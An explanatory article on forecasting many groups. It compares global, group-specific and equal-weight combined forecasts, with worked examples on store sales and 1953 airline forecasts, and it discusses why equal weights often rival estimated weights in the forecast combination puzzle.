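# Averaging a Global and a Group-Specific Forecast: When Equal Weights Capture the Gains from Heterogeneity

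## What are global, group-specific and combined forecasts?

Forecasters often have to predict the same quantity for many groups. A retailer needs next week's sales for every shop, and an economist may want next quarter's house prices for several hundred cities. The groups are similar but not identical, so the forecaster has to decide how much the forecast for one group should rely on data from the others. A *global model* is a single model fitted to the data of all groups together. A *group-specific model* is fitted only to the data of the group being forecast. A *combined forecast* averages the forecasts from the two models. The simplest version, the *equal-weight average*, gives each forecast a weight of one half.

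Equal weights don't depend on how much the groups differ or how much data each group has. Anyone who knew both could choose better weights, and statisticians have developed families of models to estimate them. The practical question is when these models are more accurate than the plain average, and by how much.

### A chain of stores

Suppose a chain has 200 stores that all sell the same product, and head office wants to forecast each store's sales for the coming week. Each store has a true average, which is what its weekly sales would average over a very long run of ordinary weeks. Across the chain, these true averages have a mean of 50 units and a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its square root gives a typical distance. Here, a typical store's true average is about 2 units above or below 50. Each store's weekly sales vary much more around its own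 average, with a variance of 40, or a typical distance of a little over 6 units, because of weather, holidays and chance. Sales in a random week at a random store therefore have a variance of 44, of which only 4 comes from differences between stores.

Head office has to estimate each store's true average from a few weeks of records, which makes it easy to mistake luck for a real difference. *Heterogeneity* means the real differences only. If each store has eight weeks on record, the recorded averages will have a variance of about 9 across the chain. Real differences between stores account for 4 of this, and the other 5 (40 divided by 8) arises because eight weeks are too few to average out the weekly swings. Even a chain of 200 identical stores would have an apparent best and worst performer. Pick and Timmermann (2024) show more generally that the spread of separately estimated coefficients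 overstates the spread of the true ones, in *Panel Data Forecasting*, a review of forecasting methods for data on many units over time.

Groups can also differ in how they respond to the same change. A price cut might double sales in a store next to a competitor and have no effect in a store with no competitor nearby. The worked example uses only differences in averages to keep the arithmetic simple, but the same reasoning applies to differences in response.

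### Four ways to forecast

When past sales are the only data, the simplest global model averages all the records from all 200 stores. That average is very close to 50, and it is the forecast for every store. The store model averages only the store's own weeks, so if a store sold 58, 49, 61 and 52 units in the four weeks on record, its forecast for next week is 55. The equal-weight average of the two forecasts is 52.5.

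A fourth option is a *structured model*, a single model that represents the differences between groups. One version, which economists call a fixed-effects model, gives each store its own baseline but assumes that all stores respond to price in the same way. A hierarchical model moves each store's estimate towards the chain's average by an amount that depends on the data, whereas the equal-weight average moves every store's estimate halfway.

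Different fields have named these options separately, and a reader who moves between them can easily miss that they are the same.

| | Economics | Forecasting and machine learning | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all groups | pooled | global, cross-learning | complete pooling |
| One model per group | individual, heterogeneous | local | no pooling |
| One model with explicit group differences | fixed effects, random effects | hybrid | multilevel, hierarchical |

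*Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues, 2022) uses "global" and "local" only to describe how a forecaster estimates a model's parameters. Global means jointly from all series, and local means separately for each. The same neural network can therefore be global in one application and local in another. A global model does not have to assume that sales in one store influence sales in another, since it can learn from all stores and still forecast each one independently. Statisticians also use "local" in an older sense, unrelated to groups, for methods such as local linear regression.

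A global model can give different groups different forecasts. If its inputs include a store's own recent sales, one formula can produce 55 for one store and 48 for another. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, proved that for any set of forecasts a local method produces, a single function of the series' histories can reproduce all of them. The result does not require the series to be alike, but the function must take in the whole history. A global model limited to the last four weeks would give the same forecast to two stores whose sales matched in those weeks but differed earlier, while two local models could give them different forecasts. The proof also shows only that such a function exists, not that a fitting procedure will find it in limited data. The global model in the running example has no store-level inputs, so it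 gives every store the same forecast, which makes the contrast between the options as sharp as it can be.

### What goes into the error

Forecasters usually compare the options by their *mean squared forecast error* (MSFE), the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes. If the forecast is 50 units for each of three weeks and sales are 44, 53 and 58, the errors are 6, 3 and 8, their squares are 36, 9 and 64, and the MSFE is about 36. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones, and here the worst week accounts for more than half of the total squared error.

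Part of this error would be there whatever the model. Even a forecaster who knew a store's true average exactly would miss the weekly swings around it, and in the chain those alone produce an MSFE of 40. The rest depends on the choice of model, and it has two components. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, a set of university course notes, give the split in its standard form:

MSFE = outcome noise + bias² + variance

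*Bias* is the gap between the truth and what the model would forecast on average if we could rerun history many times and refit the model to each new set of records. *Variance* here measures the spread of the forecasts across those reruns, just as it measured the spread of sales earlier. The split is exact as long as the noise in the new outcome is unrelated to the data used to make the forecast.

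The global model's error comes mainly from bias. If a store's true average is 53, a forecast of 50 is 3 units too low on average every week, which adds 9 to that store's MSFE. Longer records don't reduce this error, because they only make the estimate of the chain's average more precise, and that average is wrong for this store. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2025), in *Forecasting with panel data*, show in a much more general setting that the error from neglected heterogeneity remains however many groups and periods the forecaster observes. The error is easy to overlook because stores above 50 offset stores below it, so a forecast of the chain's total sales would look good. The squares of these errors cannot offset one another. Their average over all stores, which is 4 in this chain, is the *heterogeneity cost* (H), the MSFE that the global model adds by ignoring real differences between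 stores.

The store model has no such bias. Over many reruns of history, its forecasts for the store would average the correct 53. But head office has only one history, in which the four recorded weeks happened to average 55, and another four might have averaged 49. The *estimation cost* (V) is the MSFE that comes from fitting a model to so few data. It falls as records lengthen and nearly disappears with enough weeks. It also depends on the model's inputs for the week being forecast. The formulas of Pesaran and colleagues imply that a store model that includes price will be least reliable in a week when the price is far from its usual level in that store's records.

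The global model has some variance too, but very little. Kutta, Schumann and Dette (2025), in *Inference for Forecasting Accuracy*, show that for linear models the variance of individual forecasts is on the order of one over the number of periods, and that of pooled forecasts is on the order of one over the number of periods multiplied by the number of groups. For 200 stores with equal records and independent weekly swings, the global model's variance is one two-hundredth of the store model's, so head office can usually ignore it.

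Both kinds of error show up in a well-known set of measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, used data from 919 houses in the 85 counties of Minnesota. Complete pooling gave every county the same estimate, which is useless for finding the counties where residents are at high risk. No pooling gave an implausibly high estimate for Lac qui Parle County, which had only two measured houses. Gelman then removed houses one at a time and predicted each from the rest. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error, on a logarithmic scale) was 0.84 with complete pooling, 0.86 with no pooling and 0.79 with a hierarchical model. The bias from complete pooling and the variance from no pooling therefore increased the error by almost the same amount. If anything, the comparison favored the separate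 county estimates, because Gelman had to exclude from this test the houses without which a county's model could not be fitted.

Economists have often instead tested whether the coefficients of all groups are equal, and pooled only if the test found no difference. Kutta and colleagues object that with many groups these tests detect differences too small to matter, and so discourage pooling where it would improve the forecasts. Some heterogeneity is nearly always present. In the chain of stores, a test with long enough records would find it, but head office would still not know whether H is larger than V for the records it has. Kutta and colleagues therefore compare the errors of the global and group-specific forecasts directly. Pesaran and colleagues do too, and note that their framework applies to known groups, such as industries or the states of a country, as well as to single units.

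### Testing on new data

Forecast errors can be compared fairly only *out of sample*, on outcomes that were not used to fit the models or choose the weights. In the chain, a store's own mean is the number with the smallest squared error on that store's past weeks, so on those weeks the store model can never have a larger squared error than a global model that gives every store the same number, even if all 200 stores are identical. Tibshirani and Wasserman show that the error on the fitting data understates the out-of-sample error by an amount that grows with the effective number of parameters. The store models have 200 parameters in total, while the global model has one.

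The distortion is not trivial. With eight weeks per store, the store model's MSFE would be about 35 on the data used to fit it and about 45 on new weeks. Even without that comparison, 35 should raise suspicion because it is below the 40 that comes from outcome noise. EPFL's *error decomposition*, a course page from the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, gives the rule of thumb that a test error below the noise level suggests either luck on a small test set or a leak of test information into the model.

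Forecasters usually test methods on past data to avoid waiting months for new outcomes. They set aside the latest weeks, fit the models to the earlier weeks, forecast the first week held back, then move forward a week and repeat. They must also estimate any weights from the earlier weeks. The result is a table of errors with a row for each store and a column for each week. Pick and Timmermann treat the average over all groups and periods as the natural starting point for summarizing these errors. A manager who mainly fears leaving one store with empty shelves might prefer the method with the smallest error at its worst store. Pick and Timmermann warn that the ranking of methods is likely to depend on which measure the forecaster chooses.

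## When does the average of two forecasts beat both of them?

John Bates and Clive Granger argued in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted in Granger 2001) that discarding the worse of two forecasts of the same outcome is usually a mistake for someone who wants an accurate forecast, because it nearly always holds some information that the other lacks. People tend to discard it anyway, which may make sense if they want to know which model is right.

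Their example used forecasts of monthly airline passenger miles in 1953. One set came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the latest ones the most weight. The other came from the Box-Jenkins method, then new, which models how each month depends on earlier months. Granger (2001) recalls in *Combining Forecasts* that a 1963 article by Barnard had found Box-Jenkins more accurate, but that a simple average of the two sets did better than either. Liu and Vasnev (2026) reprint the monthly errors (actual minus forecast) in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*.

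| Month | Exponential smoothing | Box-Jenkins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| February | 6 | −10 | −2 |
| March | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| April | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| May | 3 | −9 | −3 |
| June | −17 | −22 | −19.5 |
| July | −24 | 10 | −7 |
| August | −16 | 2 | −7 |
| September | −12 | −11 | −11.5 |
| October | −9 | −10 | −9.5 |
| November | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| December | −13 | −7 | −10 |
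| **MSFE** | **196** | **188** | **150** |

The average's MSFE is 20% below that of the better individual forecast, although the average was closer than both forecasts only in February and July. In seven months it was further off than that month's better forecast. But choosing the better forecast each month would have required knowing when to switch, because smoothing was closer in each of the first six months and Box-Jenkins was closer in four of the last six.

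### The best weight

Barnard's average gave each forecast a weight of one half, and Bates and Granger asked whether other weights would do better still. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, credits them with the first general analysis of the problem. Let M₁ and M₂ be the MSFEs of the two forecasts, and let P be the average product of their errors. P is positive if the forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. When the first forecast has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors. Squaring it and averaging over all periods gives

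MSFE = w²M₁ + (1 − w)²M₂ + 2w(1 − w)P

Plotted against w, this is a parabola, and its lowest point is at the optimal weight

w* = (M₂ − P) / (M₁ + M₂ − 2P)

Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, writes the same formula using the correlation of the errors, c, where P = c√M₁√M₂. Bates and Granger assumed that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. The formula also holds for biased forecasts if we calculate c without subtracting the mean of each forecast's errors.

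For the airline forecasts, P is about 108, and the optimal weight on exponential smoothing is 0.47. Using this weight instead of one half lowers the MSFE only from 150.0 to 149.9. Forecasters could not have computed the optimal weight in 1953, because it depends on errors from the whole year, and estimating it from earlier errors introduces estimation error.

### What the average gains from disagreement

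With w at one half, the formula becomes

MSFE of the average = (M₁ + M₂ + 2P) / 4

Käso (2020), in *About the theory of simple average forecast combinations*, derives the MSFE of the average of any number of unbiased forecasts. It is a weighted average of the mean variance of the forecasts' errors and their mean covariance (the average product of two forecasts' errors). The variance has a weight of 50% with two forecasts but only 10% with ten, and the covariance has the remaining weight. The accuracy of the individual forecasts therefore matters much more when averaging two forecasts than when averaging many.

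For a pair, the same result has a more useful form. If the two errors in some month are a and b, then

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4

The squared error of the average forecast equals the mean of the two forecasts' squared errors minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. Both forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so the gap between them equals the gap between their errors. In July 1953 the errors were −24 and 10, a gap of 34. The mean of their squares, 576 and 100, is 338, and a quarter of the squared gap is 289. The difference is 49, the square of the average forecast's error of −7.

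This identity follows from algebra alone and needs no assumption about bias or correlation. It holds in every month, so it also holds for the year as a whole. The two airline MSFEs have a mean of 191.9, and subtracting a quarter of the mean squared gap, 41.9, gives the average's MSFE of 150.0. The amount subtracted can't be negative, so the average's MSFE is never larger than the mean of the two MSFEs. A forecaster who doesn't know which forecast is better should therefore prefer their average to choosing one at random. Käso's general bound is weaker, stating that the average of unbiased forecasts cannot have a larger MSFE than the worst of them.

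However, a wide gap is not good in itself. Adding pure random noise with a variance of 8 to one of the forecasts would raise its MSFE by 8 and the mean of the two MSFEs by 4. The noise would also widen the gap, but a quarter of the mean squared gap would offset only 2 of that increase, so the MSFE of the average forecast would rise by 2.

The identity also shows that the airline result depends heavily on July, which accounts for 57% of the year's total squared gap. Without July, the MSFEs would be 161.5 for exponential smoothing, 195.6 for Box-Jenkins and 159.2 for the average, so the average would barely beat the better forecast.

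### The condition for beating both

A forecaster who knows which forecast is better will want the average to beat that one, and the identity does not guarantee this. Let M₁ be the smaller MSFE, and let r be the ratio of the larger to the smaller root mean squared error, so that M₂ = r²M₁ and P = crM₁. The average then has an MSFE of M₁(1 + r² + 2cr)/4. This is smaller than M₁ exactly when

r² + 2cr < 3

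or, solved for r, when r < √(3 + c²) − c. The more closely the errors move together, the more similar in accuracy the two forecasts have to be.

| Correlation of the errors (c) | r must be below | Larger MSFE can exceed the smaller by up to | Reduction in MSFE if both are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 200% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 11% | 5% |

The last column uses a formula from Clements. If two forecasts have the same MSFE and their errors have correlation c, the MSFE of their average is (1 + c)/2 times as large. Averaging them therefore helps unless their errors are perfectly correlated, but at a correlation of 0.9 it reduces the MSFE by only 5%.

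Equivalently, the mean squared gap between the forecasts must be more than twice the difference between their MSFEs. This is the same as requiring the optimal weight on the worse forecast to be above one quarter, because the MSFE is a parabola in that weight and one half is then closer to the optimum than zero is. A forecaster who is fairly sure that the worse forecast deserves more than a quarter of the weight can use equal weights and expect to beat both.

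The airline forecasts easily meet the condition, with an r of 1.02 and a c of 0.56, so r² + 2cr is 2.20. A second example from Bates and Granger, which Clements revisits, does not. It combines linear-trend and exponential-trend forecasts of an index of British gas, electricity and water output. From 1950 to 1965 the squared errors sum to 263.3 for the linear forecasts and 84.4 for the exponential ones. The ratio of these sums, r², is 3.1, which is already above 3, and the positive correlation of the errors raises r² + 2cr further. Clements's yearly errors give a total of about 110 for the equal-weight average, clearly worse than the exponential forecasts alone. Including the linear forecasts can still help, since a weight of 0.16 on them and 0.84 on the exponential ones lowers the total to 78.8, but 0.16 is well below the one quarter needed for an equal-weight average to beat the better forecast.

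Even that small gain came from offsetting biases, because the exponential trend mostly forecast too much output and the linear trend too little. Clements reports that if the forecaster instead corrects each forecast by the mean of its own past errors, the exponential forecasts alone reach 77.0, better than the combination, and the best weight on the linear ones becomes negative. Bates and Granger had themselves warned that combining two forecasts that differ only in the assumed form of the relationship need not improve on the better one. They were more hopeful about combining forecasts that draw on different variables.

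According to Wallis, the optimal weighting fails to improve on the better forecast only if that forecast is already the best possible, in which case its weight is one. In the notation above, this happens when cr = 1, and the error of the worse forecast is then the error of the better one plus something unrelated to it. The equal-weight average is always less accurate than the better forecast in this case, because r² + 2 is above 3 when r is above 1.

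### Noise that both forecasts share

In practice, forecast errors are usually highly correlated, so judging by the table, averaging might seem seldom worthwhile. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) examined 1,229 pairs of forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey about the US economy. For forecasts of real GDP, only one pair had negatively correlated errors, few correlations were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to 1. Much of this correlation comes from unforeseeable shocks to the economy, which push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

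This shared noise raises c but has no effect on whether the average wins. If the noise has variance s² and is unrelated to the forecasts, then M₁ = s² + m₁ and M₂ = s² + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the errors that the models add. The average product of the errors contains the same noise, so P = s² + p, where p is the average product of the added errors. Substituting these into the formula for equal weights gives

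MSFE of the average = s² + (m₁ + m₂ + 2p) / 4

The noise adds the same amount to all three MSFEs, so it cancels when we compare them. The condition is still r² + 2cr < 3, but r and c are now calculated from the added errors alone. Chan and Pauwels (2015) prove a more general version in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*. They split each forecast's error into the error of the best available forecast and a deviation from it. If the two parts are independent, any comparison between two sets of weights depends only on the deviations.

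Suppose the weekly swings at a store from the chain have a variance of 40, and two models add uncorrelated errors of 2 and 5. The MSFEs are then 42 and 45, and the full errors have a correlation of 0.92. The average still beats both models, because it adds only 1.75, less than the 2 added by the better model. The ratio of the added errors is 2.5, which is below the threshold of 3. If the second model added 7 instead of 5, the ratio would be 3.5 and the average would add 2.25, making it worse than the better model. Comparing r² + 2cr for the full errors with 3 gives the same answers, but by narrow margins, since it is 2.98 in the first case and 3.02 in the second.

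Noise makes the benefit harder to see. In the first case, averaging removes an eighth of the better model's added error, but this lowers the total MSFE by only 0.6%, from 42 to 41.75. A short test can easily get the ranking wrong, and the airline example has twelve test periods. Chan and Pauwels simulated a series and compared the average of two flawed forecasts with the forecast from the process that generated the data. With only five test periods, the average had the lower MSFE in more than 40% of the runs, even though it was the less accurate forecast.

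### Mistakes that averaging leaves in place

Forecasts can also share avoidable errors. These do not affect the gap between the forecasts, so averaging cannot remove them. From September to December 1953, both airline forecasts were too high every month, and so was their average. Liu and Vasnev found that the average's errors in consecutive months had a correlation of about 0.54. Adding half of the previous month's error to each new combined forecast would have cut the MSFE from 150 to 103, a larger reduction than averaging had achieved. However, they tested this correction on the same twelve months in which they had found the pattern, which overstates its benefit. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a correction of about one half also often helped, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead.

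Wallis analyses a subtler loss, which arises even if every forecaster uses the available information well. Suppose that a public estimate of a company's earnings has an MSFE of 12, that two analysts each have an equally accurate private estimate, and that the three errors are uncorrelated. Each analyst averages the public estimate with a private one and reaches an MSFE of 6. The analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because both use the public estimate, and the average of their forecasts has an MSFE of 4.5. That beats both analysts, but a plain average of the three original estimates would reach 4. The analysts' average gives the public estimate too much weight, one half instead of one third. Reweighting the two analysts does not help as long as their weights sum to one, since the public estimate makes up half of each forecast. Wallis instead adds the public estimate as a further forecast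 with a negative weight. Here, four thirds of the analysts' average minus one third of the public estimate equals the plain average of the three original estimates.

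## Why do equal weights so often rival estimated weights?

Forecasters have to estimate the optimal weights from past errors. On new data, the estimated weights often do no better than equal weights, and sometimes do worse. Researchers call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts - On Why Averaging beats Optimal Linear Weights*, trace the observation to Bates and Granger's original article.

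Equal weights' success is puzzling because the weights look easy to estimate. If the weights on two forecasts must sum to one, a forecaster can regress the outcome minus the second forecast on the first forecast minus the second, and the slope is the weight on the first. Combining two forecasts therefore requires estimating only one number, and combining m forecasts requires m − 1. Linear regression usually works well with so few coefficients.

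### The evidence

Clemen (1989) catalogued more than 200 works in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. The review does not calculate an average gain across studies, so the case for simple combinations rests on individual results. In the 1982 M-competition, for example, researchers applied many forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series. The simple average was the more accurate of the two ways they tried of combining forecasts.

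*The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983), a follow-up study, tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two of them did beat the simple average. For Clemen, the main lesson was that forecasters should usually ignore the correlations between errors when they calculate weights, as Newbold and Granger had found in 1974. The early evidence therefore counts more against the full optimal formula than against weights that depend only on each forecast's own accuracy.

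Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average less accurate than an autoregression, which forecasts growth from its own past values. Combinations of these forecasts often beat the autoregression, and the most successful ones, such as the mean, responded least to each forecast's recent accuracy.

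In *Combining expert forecasts: Can anything beat the simple average?*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) used the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters to compare the simple average with weights based on past performance, regression weights and several other schemes. Few schemes beat the average for GDP growth and unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of schemes they had tried, they warned against expecting those gains to last.

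Elliott and Liao ran a larger comparison on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, using all 6,648 sets of three forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same quarters. On the data used to estimate the weights, the average was always less accurate than the regression weights, as it must be. Out of sample, it was more accurate in about half of the sets. The sets share many forecasters, so they are far from independent tests. Still, this is a milder result than the word "puzzle" suggests, because the regression weights were not reliably worse than equal weights, even though they weren't worth the effort of estimating.

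### The cost of estimating a weight

The usual explanation is estimation error, and with two forecasts we can work out how much it costs. Let G be the mean squared gap between the forecasts and M* the MSFE at the optimal weight w*. The MSFE is a parabola in the weight, so using some other weight w adds

(w − w*)² × G

Equal weights add (½ − w*)²G to the mean squared error. An estimated weight adds G times the squared distance between the estimate and w*. By standard regression theory, that squared distance averages about M*/(T × G) when the forecaster has T past periods, so the average addition is about M*/T.

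When the forecasts are nearly the same, the data provide little information about the right weight, but a wrong weight also adds little error. These two effects cancel, so estimating the weight raises the MSFE by 1/T of its optimal value, however similar the forecasts are.

Elliott and Liao give the general version, in which estimating the weights of m forecasts from T periods raises the MSFE by a fraction (m − 1)/T. With two forecasts and 40 periods this is 2.5%, so the optimal weights are worth estimating only if they improve on equal weights by more than 2.5%. With seven forecasts over the same 40 periods, they must improve on equal weights by more than 15%. Elliott and Liao describe this as the best case for regression, since it assumes that the variances and correlations of the errors stay constant.

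For the airline forecasts from 1953, the optimal weight lowers the MSFE by only 0.1 relative to equal weights, far too little to justify estimating it. An estimate from twelve months of errors would typically miss the optimal weight by about 0.27, which would add about 12.5 to the MSFE.

We can also ask how unequal two forecasts must be before an estimated weight pays. If the larger MSFE is r² times the smaller and the errors have correlation c, the MSFE of equal weights exceeds the optimum by a fraction

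(r² − 1)² / (4r²(1 − c²))

Setting this equal to 1/T gives the break-even points below. Each entry in the last three columns is the percentage by which the worse forecast's MSFE exceeds the better one's at break-even.

| Past periods | Cost of estimating the weight | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3% | 77% | 64% | 29% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 37% | 31% | 15% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 15% | 13% | 6% |

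With 40 periods and a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster should prefer equal weights unless one forecast's MSFE is at least 31% larger than the other's. If the difference is between 31% and 70%, the average still beats both forecasts, but an estimated weight should do better. At a correlation of 0.9 there is no such range, because the average stops beating the better forecast once the MSFEs differ by 11%, and an estimated weight becomes worthwhile only at 15%.

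Noise in the outcome makes estimated weights harder to justify. In the earlier example of a store with two models that add errors of 2 and 5, equal weights reduce the added error to 1.75, and optimal weights would reduce it to 1.43, a further gain of 0.32. But estimating the weights adds an error that is a fraction of the whole MSFE, which is about 41.4 because it includes the weekly swings. Those swings make it hard to tell which model is better. A store would need about 129 weeks of past forecasts for estimated weights to match equal weights, unless head office estimated one weight for many stores together.

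### What happens when weights are random

Smith and Wallis (2009) gave the standard account of the estimation-error explanation, using simulations and an empirical example. They concluded that a simple average should beat a combination with estimated weights when the optimal weights are close to equal. They also concluded that forecasters who estimate weights should ignore the correlations between forecast errors. In one well-known case, they found that the advantage of the simple average was too small to matter in practice.

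Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation in *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016). The usual derivation of optimal weights treats them as fixed numbers, although in practice they depend on the same kind of noisy data as the forecasts. First, estimating the weights can introduce bias even if both forecasts are unbiased. If the weight on one forecast tends to be large when that forecast is unusually high, the combination will be too high on average. Second, the variation in the weight adds to the variance of the combined forecast. The optimal combination is then no longer guaranteed to be at least as accurate as each individual forecast.

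Their simulations show which effect matters. They generated series in which each value depends on the previous two, and combined a forecast based on the latest value with one based on the value before it. Both forecasts used the true parameters, so only the weight had to be estimated, using 30 periods of data. They ran each setting a million times. Four of the settings show the pattern.

| Effect of the last value and the one before | Mean estimated weight | MSFE, equal weights | MSFE, estimated optimal weight | MSFE, weight ignoring correlation |
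|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.54 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 and −0.6 | 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 and −0.7 | 0.27 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 2.32 |

In the first setting the two forecasts are equally accurate, so one half is the optimal weight and the whole difference between 1.03 and 1.07 comes from estimating the weight. Before rounding, this difference is 3.5%, close to the 3.3% that the 1/T rule predicts for 30 periods. In the third setting, the estimated weight only ties with one half, even though its mean is 0.27. In the last setting, where one forecast should get most of the weight, the estimated weight beats one half by 16%.

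The bias was negligible in every setting, so almost all of the loss in accuracy came from the variance of the weights. This also explains the advice to ignore correlations. Ignoring them gives each forecast a weight equal to the other forecast's MSFE divided by the sum of the two MSFEs. This weight isn't optimal when the errors are correlated, but it varies much less from sample to sample. In the four settings above, it is never more than 0.2% worse than equal weights, and in the last it captures most of the available gain.

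### Weights that change over time

Optimal weights can change over time, because forecasters change their methods and a model that does well in a boom may do badly in a recession. More data therefore helps less than it would if the weights were constant. A regression on the whole history estimates an average of past optimal weights, which may suit no particular period. Using only recent data keeps the estimate up to date but makes it noisier. With two forecasts, cutting the history from 40 periods to 20 doubles the loss of accuracy from estimating the weights, from 2.5% to 5%.

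For the airline forecasts, weights estimated on the first half of 1953 would have performed badly in the second half. The optimal weight on exponential smoothing was 1.26 in the first half, with −0.26 on Box-Jenkins, but only 0.22 in the second. A forecaster who applied the first-half weights to the second half would have had an MSFE of 349, against 94 for equal weights. Ignoring the correlation would have given smoothing a weight of 0.64 and reduced the MSFE to 119, still worse than equal weights.

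The difference between the two halves could be chance, because the first estimate uses only six months of data and has a standard error of about 0.6. It therefore does not establish that the optimal weight changed in the summer. In short records, it is generally hard to tell unstable weights from badly estimated ones, which makes the explanation hard to test.

Stock and Watson give the best reason to take instability seriously. They found that the success of combinations that ignore recent performance is hard to explain with a theory in which the relationships between forecasts stay constant. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) tested three weighting methods based only on past accuracy. For a fixed pool of forecasters of Walmart's sales, these methods mostly beat the simple mean. In the Survey of Professional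 Forecasters, where participants come and go, they did worse than the mean in eight of nine comparisons. The two applications differ in other ways too, so the changing membership is only a plausible cause of the worse results.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if optimal weights offer small gains over equal weights. A 2.5% increase in the MSFE from estimating the weights would hardly matter if optimal weights cut the MSFE by 20%. Most earlier work had measured the loss from estimation error, while Elliott and Liao studied the possible gain from optimal weights.

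They first looked at pairs of professional forecasters. To set aside the unforeseeable shocks that all forecasters share, they estimated the foreseeable part of GDP growth with a simple autoregression and compared the forecasts with that estimate. The forecasters' errors had similar variances, and the correlations between the errors were all positive and mostly high. Both facts leave little room for estimated weights to improve on equal weights.

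Equal weights are exactly optimal when each forecast's error has the same total covariance with all the forecasts' errors, including its own variance. With two forecasts, this means that their errors have the same variance. With more than two, many patterns of unequal correlations can satisfy the condition, and the loss from equal weights is small near any of these patterns. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call the condition the "Golden Criterion" and describe it as missing from the literature, although Elliott and Liao cite a 2016 textbook for it.

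To see how large the gains usually are, Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices, keeping only those with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For the great majority, optimal weights gained less than 5% over equal weights. With seven forecasts, the loss from estimating the weights is 6% with 100 past periods and 3% with 200. Nearly all the gains were below 6%, and about 90% were below 3%.

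They also showed that, under the same restrictions, equal weights do worst when one group of forecasts has uncorrelated errors and the forecasts in another group largely repeat one another. The optimal weights then drop the second group and average the first. Suppose two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with a variance of 1, and a third is equally accurate but its error has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the others. The optimal weights are one half, one half and zero, which give an error variance of 0.50, compared with 0.56 for the average of all three. If unforeseeable shocks add another 1 to the MSFE, the gain from using the optimal weights is 3.7%, and the forecaster needs more than 54 past periods for estimated weights to beat equal weights.

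Redundant forecasts do more harm as their number grows. An average of eight forecasts, six of them near-copies of one another, gives three quarters of the weight to what is essentially one forecast. The table below shows the average MSFE in four of Elliott and Liao's simulations, all with 100 past periods. The subset method compares groups of forecasts and takes the plain average of the group with the smallest past MSFE.

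| Forecasts | Optimal weights, if known | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 uncorrelated, 6 near-copies | 1.500 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |
| 7 uncorrelated, 1 redundant | 1.143 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |
| 7 with random correlations | 1.404 | 1.427 | 1.495 | 1.464 |
| 7 with random correlations, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.469 | 1.398 | 1.465 |

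The subset method is 12% better than equal weights in the first row. It is worse in the next two, where dropping forecasts helps little and searching for a subset introduces error.

In the last row, where the simulation allows negative optimal weights, estimated weights beat equal weights by about 5%, even after accounting for estimation error. The conclusion that gains are small therefore depends on ruling out such weights. The survey data support the assumptions of similar variances and positive correlations, but these do not by themselves rule out negative weights. Claeskens and colleagues show that with two forecasts, a negative weight is optimal whenever the correlation is larger than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. At a correlation of 0.9, this happens when the larger standard deviation exceeds the smaller by a little over 11%.

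With two forecasts, dropping the redundant one leaves a single forecast. Estimating the weights also adds less error for a pair than for any larger combination, because there is only one weight to estimate. Results for seven or fifty forecasts therefore overstate the case for equal weights when there are only two.

### Weights shrunk towards equality

A forecaster can also compromise between equal and estimated weights. *The use of prior information in forecast combination* (Diebold and Pauly, 1990; working paper 1987) proposes moving the estimated weights part of the way towards equality, which is partial pooling applied to the weights.

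The case for this is easy to derive. Let A be the MSFE that equal weights add to the optimum and C the MSFE that estimated weights add. If we move the estimated weights a fraction λ of the way towards equality, and the estimates are right on average, the expected addition is

λ²A + (1 − λ)²C

The best choice is λ = C/(A + C), which adds AC/(A + C) to the MSFE. This is less than either A or C, so the right amount of shrinkage beats both extremes. For the store with two models, A is 0.32, and C is 0.80 with a year of past forecasts. The best λ is then 0.71, and the addition falls to 0.23. This gives an MSFE of 41.66, which is 0.2% lower than the 41.75 from equal weights. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate λ, which may cancel this small gain.

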